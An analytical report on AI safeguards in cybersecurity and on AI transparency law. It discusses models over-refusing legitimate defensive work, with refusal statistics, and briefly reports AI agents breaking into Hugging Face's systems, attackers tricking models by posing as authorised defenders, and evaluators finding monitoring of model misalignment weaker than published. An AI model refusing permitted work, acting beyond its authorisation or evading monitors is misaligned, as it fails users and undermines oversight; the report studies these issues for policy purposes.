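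The intruder had split its code into pieces and encrypted it. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to decipher most of it, and says analysis with AI took hours instead of days. Onyx reports that the decoded material revealed about four times as many stolen secrets, mostly access tokens, as the first automated scan. If Hugging Face had given up after the refusals, it might have left many of those tokens valid.

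Blocking this work did little to prevent misuse, because anyone who wanted similar help for a bad purpose could have downloaded GLM-5.2 too.

Hugging Face called this an "asymmetry problem" because its staff faced restrictions and the attacker faced none, but it said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards itself, though Hugging Face suspected at the time that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one. The case is therefore good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but it doesn't show how many criminals they stop.

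### Benign on paper

Earlier that month, Anthropic had included log analysis and malware reverse engineering among the benign uses that Fable 5 should mostly allow. Hugging Face's work fitted that description, but its logs were full of text that would look dangerous in almost any other setting.

Because a classifier relies mostly on content, its mistakes will tend to affect the people dealing with the worst incidents. A log with thousands of attack commands looks more like an attack than a log with one failed login.

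Users also had no obvious remedy for this kind of mistake. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page from July, explained how professionals could apply for access to high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting flaws. It was unclear whether this programme covered people whose benign requests had set off the classifier, but users could be directed to it after such a refusal. AppSec Santa (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to explain how a piece of malware stole access tokens, and receiving a refusal with a link to the programme.

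By October, Anthropic's description was closer to what users experienced. In a new version of its help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic acknowledges that malware analysis "may be interrupted by our safety classifiers" and invites affected professionals to apply. This is more useful to security teams than the July list because it gives them a reason to arrange access before an attack. But it also means defenders may need permission for work that Anthropic had called benign. If Anthropic published the measured block rate for each activity on the July list, with real attack logs among the examples tested, customers could see how far the classifiers depart from the policy.

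### How often models refuse defenders

The most detailed measurements come from three older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from legitimate defenders in a competition where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The researchers used software to search the answers for typical refusal phrases, and also counted vague answers that avoided practical detail as refusals.

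Overall, the models refused 12.2% of requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The type of task made a bigger difference.

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The high refusal rate for hardening is surprising because an attacker usually has little use for such help. Log analysis drew no refusals, unlike Hugging Face's requests, but the company's logs contained encrypted attack code, which made its task more like malware analysis. A policy that simply permits "log analysis" covers both easy and difficult cases.

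Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the others. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but their percentages are consistent with comparing the first group to all the remaining requests, which probably differed in more than vocabulary.

Vocabulary alone does not explain the refusals either. The researchers trained a program to predict them and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.827 when it used a numerical representation of the whole request, but only 0.572 when it used the presence of attack words and claims of authorisation. A defender therefore can't count on avoiding a refusal by replacing a few suspicious words.

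Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that included a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of requests without one. When the researchers removed these statements, the 21.8% refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison because the tasks stayed the same, although a model may also answer differently on a second attempt.

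The study's most striking result is that the models refused 50.0% of requests that contained both attack words and a claim of authorisation. This figure deserves little weight because, judging from the published percentages, it is based on only about ten requests.

A company can't use these rates to predict how often it would meet a refusal in 2026, because the models are two years old and developers now also use separate classifiers, which may make different mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were still seeing high refusal rates in August, but this is not a measurement. The models also help in some cases. LeMagIT's *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité* describes how Anna Pham of the security company Huntress gave the same malware to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3. Claude finished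 faster, but Kimi found a technical clue that Claude missed.

### Attackers who pose as defenders

Developers have a reason not to believe everyone who claims to be a defender. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that in recent breaches, attackers tricked models into thinking they were doing legitimate defensive work. The report gives no figures for how common the trick is or how often it succeeds, but an attacker can easily type that a test is authorised.

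Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. If so, that association is too strong. A model should not write exploits on the basis of an unsupported claim, but treating the claim as suspicious penalises honest users for explaining themselves. Hugging Face's staff could have described their emergency in detail and still had no way to prove it within the conversation.

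Developers can avoid refusing defenders through trusted access, which tries to separate them from attackers by checking users before they send a request. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told CNA that American companies should "rethink the architecture of access rather than abandon safety". Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wants to go further and give all defenders more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. That would remove the obstacle for attackers as well as defenders.

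### What the programmes check and unlock

OpenAI had such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, before the intrusion. CyberScoop reported in May that the programme covered malware analysis and other defensive work. OpenAI added Hugging Face to it only after the attack, according to OpenAI's account of the incident (OpenAI, 2026).

In August OpenAI introduced two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol with looser safeguards for work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking repairs. Daybreak Red is for work such as confirming that an attacker could exploit a new flaw. It includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to accept requests that GPT-5.6 Sol may refuse. The National CIO Review's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* notes that OpenAI combines the looser restrictions with tighter requirements for users and limits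 on what agents can do.

Anthropic's programme had a single level until October and now has three. The current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them.

| Level | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals with a paid account | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
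| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. For Defense Access, an organisation must also confirm that its staff use more than a password to log in and that, at least once a week, it replaces the keys its programs use to reach Claude.

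Red Team Access requires more evidence because the work it allows is more useful to criminals. A testing company can show a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. An internal team must prove that its employer has a security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These requirements give Anthropic some evidence that the tests are authorised, which a classifier cannot get from a request, but Anthropic still relies on the applicant's word for individual tests. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

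No level permits extortion, mass destruction of data or attacks that overload a service. Anthropic warns that approved users may still have permitted work blocked by mistake.

### Small teams and emergencies

Critics of safeguards worry that special access will go mainly to large companies. Defense Access partly addresses this by letting independent researchers and volunteer maintainers of open-source software apply on their own. Small testing companies without accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if they have been registered for a year, employ two certified testers and can document recent work. Individuals who write exploits for legitimate research cannot get Red Team Access.

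Some teams may be refused access for reasons they cannot change. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an organisation to share its access, and is more cautious with companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible concerns about misuse, but a hospital in a country with an intrusive government needs to analyse malware as much as any other hospital. For that work, refusing the hospital access may be riskier than granting it.

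To reach defenders who have little time or money, OpenAI announced a pilot that combines access with training for American local governments, tribal authorities and water systems. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* sets aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. Money and training matter because a small water company may have nobody who could use a more permissive model safely.

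Delay is a more serious objection in an emergency. In July, Anthropic aimed to answer applications within two business days. The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, so Anthropic might not have answered even a same-day application until Tuesday. By then, Hugging Face had already shut the agents out. Anthropic's target rose to seven business days in early October and has since fallen to two days for Defense Access.

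Companies can avoid the wait by applying in advance. Those that don't can call a specialist. OpenAI's approved partners are allowed to use its models for incident response on behalf of customers, and Anthropic lets security companies apply to offer similar services. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model tested and ready on one's own machines. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns defenders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. Old attack logs are a better test of a team's chosen model than harmless examples, which may not set off the classifiers.

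Advance approval leaves out companies that never expected to need it. Developers could give them temporary access to malware analysis alone, while staff monitor the account and finish the checks later. An impostor would gain much less from this than from help with writing exploits, so the initial checks could be faster.

### False credentials and private data

A criminal may have a genuine passport and a registered company. Identity checks make that person easier to find afterwards, but they do not reveal what the person intends. Attackers could also steal an approved user's account. Anthropic's login requirements make theft harder, and the separate levels limit what an attacker can access with a stolen account. Monitoring may catch an approved user who begins to behave like an attacker.

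Anthropic normally requires participants to let it store their data so that monitoring is possible. This is a particular problem after a break-in, because the logs may contain stolen passwords or customers' records. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. That arrangement would preserve some monitoring, though customers would still have to send the data to Claude for analysis.

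Hugging Face avoided this exposure by running GLM-5.2 itself, so none of the attack data, or the credentials in it, left the company's systems. A smaller organisation may not have the computers or staff to do the same, and would then have to trust a provider. But a company that can run a capable local model has a good reason to keep one for its most sensitive logs, even if it has qualified for trusted access.

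## EU and California law: what must be written down and who may read it

Model cards and system cards began as voluntary documents, so companies could decide what to put in them. Two laws now make some records compulsory. The European Union's AI Act has taken effect in stages since 2024, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has applied since January 2026. Under the EU law, most of the detail goes to regulators and business customers. California relies more on publication, but lets companies black out parts of what they publish.

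### Three duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act's most detailed documentation rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess borrowers. They cover a system's uses, its resistance to attack and the written record of how its developer weighed the two.

Article 9 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, to manage risks. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the current wording, including amendments from July 2026. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system for its intended purpose, and evaluate risks under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Misuse in this sense doesn't require bad intent, so it can include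 an employer trusting a score too much as well as a fraudster exploiting the system.

The provider must test the system before selling it, and during development where appropriate, against metrics and thresholds it chose in advance. Some risk may remain if the provider judges it acceptable. Article 9 also requires providers to consider how their risk-management measures affect one another and to balance them appropriately, so a company can't add defences without considering their effect on accuracy.

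The Act requires less of providers for misuse than for intended use. One paragraph of Article 9 requires countermeasures for risks from intended use, although a later one requires providers to reduce all the risks they have evaluated as far as is technically feasible. *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that providers should not have to train a system further to deal with foreseeable misuse, though it encourages them to. It also says they should describe such misuse in the instructions for use. A provider could therefore sometimes include a warning where retraining the model would have worked better.

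Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, and requires measures against them "where appropriate". The Act sets no minimum score, so a provider needs a threat model to decide which measures are appropriate.

Annex IV lists what goes into the technical documentation. The provider explains its design choices, describes the training data in datasheets, and includes signed test reports, the cybersecurity measures and an account of its risk management. It also has to record decisions about any trade-offs it made in meeting the Act's requirements. This is an improvement on Appel's proposed security section for model cards, which had no place for the drawbacks of defences. Under another passage of Recital 65, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, providers are expected to justify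 and document significant decisions. Even so, a provider might write only that it had balanced accuracy and robustness, and a regulator would learn almost nothing from that.

### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a company in Lyon builds a tool that scores job applications (the company and its figures are invented). Its technical documentation could begin like this.

| Subject | What the company writes |
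|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The tool suggests the order in which recruiters read applications for office jobs. Recruiters still read all of them. |
| Risk in intended use | People who took years off to care for children may get lower scores. |
| Foreseeable misuse | A recruiter with 2,000 applications rejects everyone below a certain score unread. A manager uses the tool to decide whom to dismiss. |
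| Attackers | Applicants hide instructions to the tool in white text. A recruitment agency supplies false hiring records so that the tool learns to favour its candidates. |

The company tests two defences against hidden text on 10,000 applications, of which 100 contain instructions to award the top score. One defence rejects every file that contains invisible text. It stops 90 of the 100 attacks but also rejects 297 (3%) of the 9,900 honest applicants, because some CV templates include invisible labels for screen readers. Blind applicants are especially likely to use those templates.

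The company could instead convert each application to a picture and read only the visible words. This stops 95 attacks and rejects nobody, but it garbles 99 honest applications with unusual layouts, which recruiters must then score by hand. The company chooses this method, although it needs more computing power and staff time. Under Annex IV, it should record the choice and its reasons. It should also include both sets of test results in the file, because a regulator who saw only the 95% success rate could not tell that the company had avoided excluding blind applicants.

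As with a lender's model, a limit on queries would hinder both attackers and auditors checking for discrimination. Article 15 is about outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, which these auditors don't do. The Act does not explicitly require the company to list people with good reasons to probe its tool, but it would be wise to do so and to give auditors a separate account.

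Few people would read the file. The company keeps it for ten years and gives it to a national authority on request. For this type of system, the company checks its own compliance, so it may start selling the tool before any outsider has seen the documentation. Employers receive instructions that cover accuracy, robustness and foreseeable misuse, and a public EU database contains a short description of the tool. Employers have to tell applicants that they use it. Applicants can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in a decision that significantly affects them, but they have no right to see the test results, even those that would explain why it garbled their CV.

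None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators did this partly so that companies would have technical standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. That is sensible, because "appropriate" robustness is hard to design for without a standard. But the Act generally covers high-risk systems launched before the deadline only if their design later changes significantly. The company in Lyon therefore has an incentive to launch before then and change its system as little as possible afterwards.

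### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act already requires developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to document how they trained and tested each model. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request this technical documentation. Developers must also give separate information about the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it, and publish a summary of the training data.

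The EU published a Code of Practice in 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Its Model Documentation Form marks each item for the AI Office, for national authorities or for companies that build on the model. Developers of free open-source models don't have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other companies, unless their models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

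Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them against attack, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. If they follow the Code, they send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, normally before release. In it, they describe the model's risks, tests and safeguards, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also state the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold, which is useful because a jailbreak or a new tool can make the assessment obsolete. They need to publish only a summary of the report, and only where it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary omits details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

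### California's law

California's Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. The Act does not cover discrimination by a CV-screening tool, even if it affects many people.

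| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk | Large developers | The public |
| Transparency report with each new model, giving its intended uses and restrictions on use | All covered developers | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments for that model, and of outside evaluators' involvement | Large developers | The public |
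| Summary of risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services |

A company can put the transparency report in its system card. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If it does, it must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. This is a good rule because readers at least learn that something is missing. The company doesn't have to send the full text to a regulator, whereas in the EU the AI Office receives far more than the public does.

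The documents a company writes to comply with the law can also differ from the ones it uses to make decisions. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for the California law and the EU Code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) calls its older Preparedness Framework the foundation for managing the most serious risks. According to the new framework, the older one may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal computing thresholds. A reader who wants to know how OpenAI decides on a release therefore needs to read both.

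Anthropic has a similar pair of documents, a compliance framework and a scaling policy. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin complained that the framework is weaker than the policy and contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. Dario Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Companies do need to revise their methods quickly, but that is a poor reason to leave internal use out of a binding document, because models can harm outsiders even when only the company is using them. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

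### Duties that apply in December 2026

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for new general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2026 | California's Act |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | EU duty to mark AI-generated content, and bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
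| 2 August 2027 | EU duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | EU rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | EU rules for high-risk systems built into products |

The law firm VdA lists the marking duty among those the EU postponed, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS describes the new bans. The July amendments also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

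The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Embarrassment may be a stronger deterrent, but only if somebody discovers that a published document was false or incomplete.

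### Recording risk before release

Readers learn little about dangers during training and testing from a document published with the finished product. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that this evidence and the Hugging Face intrusion had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

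Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and, since February 2026, a separate risk report every three to six months. Anthropic says the risk reports focus on a few catastrophic risks and go further than the cards. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) also covers unreleased models and describes how the company monitors its own use of Claude. Readers can therefore follow a risk between releases if the public version contains enough of the evidence.

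Anthropic did publish some embarrassing evidence in its August report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report disclosed that the filters had been off for contractors for eleven months. Anthropic also gave itself a worse safety verdict than in February. But outsiders can't tell how the disclosed failures compare with anything Anthropic left out.

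### What METR learned from the full version

Evaluators who had read the full August report could make that comparison for one chapter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the nonprofit evaluator METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less credit to the safeguards and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

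Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public gave the reviewers a lower opinion of its monitoring than the public evidence would have, so even a careful reader of the published report would have thought too well of the monitoring. Anthropic did not necessarily withhold the examples to make its monitoring look better, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that the withheld examples made the monitoring look worse, without disclosing the examples themselves, so readers could lower their estimate too.

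The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but did not, and it made no redactions, though the reviewers changed some wording after its comments. An unused veto can still matter, because reviewers may soften a criticism to make sure it is published.

### Terms for assessors inside the companies

Embedded assessors work inside a company with access closer to an employee's. Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access in October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have offices, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The table compares these terms with those of other recent assessments.

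| Assessment | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring system, July–August 2026 | One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, with internal code, documents and some technical staff | They published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact it, and they could not disclose the redactions. |
| Anthropic's misalignment chapter, October 2026 | Internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review. |
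| Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Private risk report, internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information. METR could disclose that it had done so, and whether its findings depended on the missing material. |
| METR's employee-like access to Anthropic, from October 2026 | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions. METR can object to them publicly. |

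The OpenAI terms in the table come from Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report that the public has not seen. In November the company announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

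METR has the best terms of any evaluator at Anthropic. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio has that level of access while it reviews the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has good reason to check such a review for dangerous details, but it could do that with a right to redact. A right of approval also lets it block a conclusion it doesn't like.

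Companies agreed to these freedoms only after some resistance. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, though both had publicly endorsed editorial independence the month before. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. The companies feared that assessors might carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic addresses this at METR with a barrier inside the nonprofit. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

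Companies also choose their assessors and sometimes pay them. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though it concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they report it. METR has a different weakness, because it needs companies to keep giving it access. The group's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's working relationships limited how hard it pushed back when companies removed material.

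Anthropic compares embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objects that the arrangement falls far short of bank examiners' standards of independence. The objection is fair, since a bank cannot send its examiners away, whereas METR's access depends on company policy and neither the AI Act nor California's law gives it a right to stay.

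### For and against redaction

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for secrecy: some information could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive. Both reasons came up in November, when METR reported that AI was helping Anthropic improve its models roughly twice as fast as before on well-specified tests. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks on the assessment, but Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version.

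The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is stronger than most arguments for commercial secrecy, because publication could itself cause the harm that the assessment was about.

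Anthropic also kept private its uncertainty about how much AI was speeding up its research, though publishing this would have given competitors no method to copy. In the public August report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less certain. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

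The difference affected METR's verdict. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold for automated research. Readers of the public report had less reason to suspect that the threshold had been crossed.

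Secrecy about safeguards needs a separate justification. Announcing that an image classifier has a defence barely helps an attacker, but a list of commands that a monitoring system misses could help a great deal until the company fixes the system. The company could reasonably withhold the list while publishing how often the monitor fails and when the company expects to fix it. If the company withholds the failure rate too, outsiders cannot tell a strong defence from a weak one, and the company has less reason to improve the monitor.

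This kind of secrecy would be easier to challenge if California's rule on describing and justifying redactions required companies to give a separate reason for each one. A company might be able to justify removing a training method as a trade secret, for example, but not the number of months a filter was off. An assessor with the full text could then check whether each reason was true and whether the missing passage would change a reader's opinion of the risk. METR already has the right to do much of this at Anthropic, but only under an agreement with the company.
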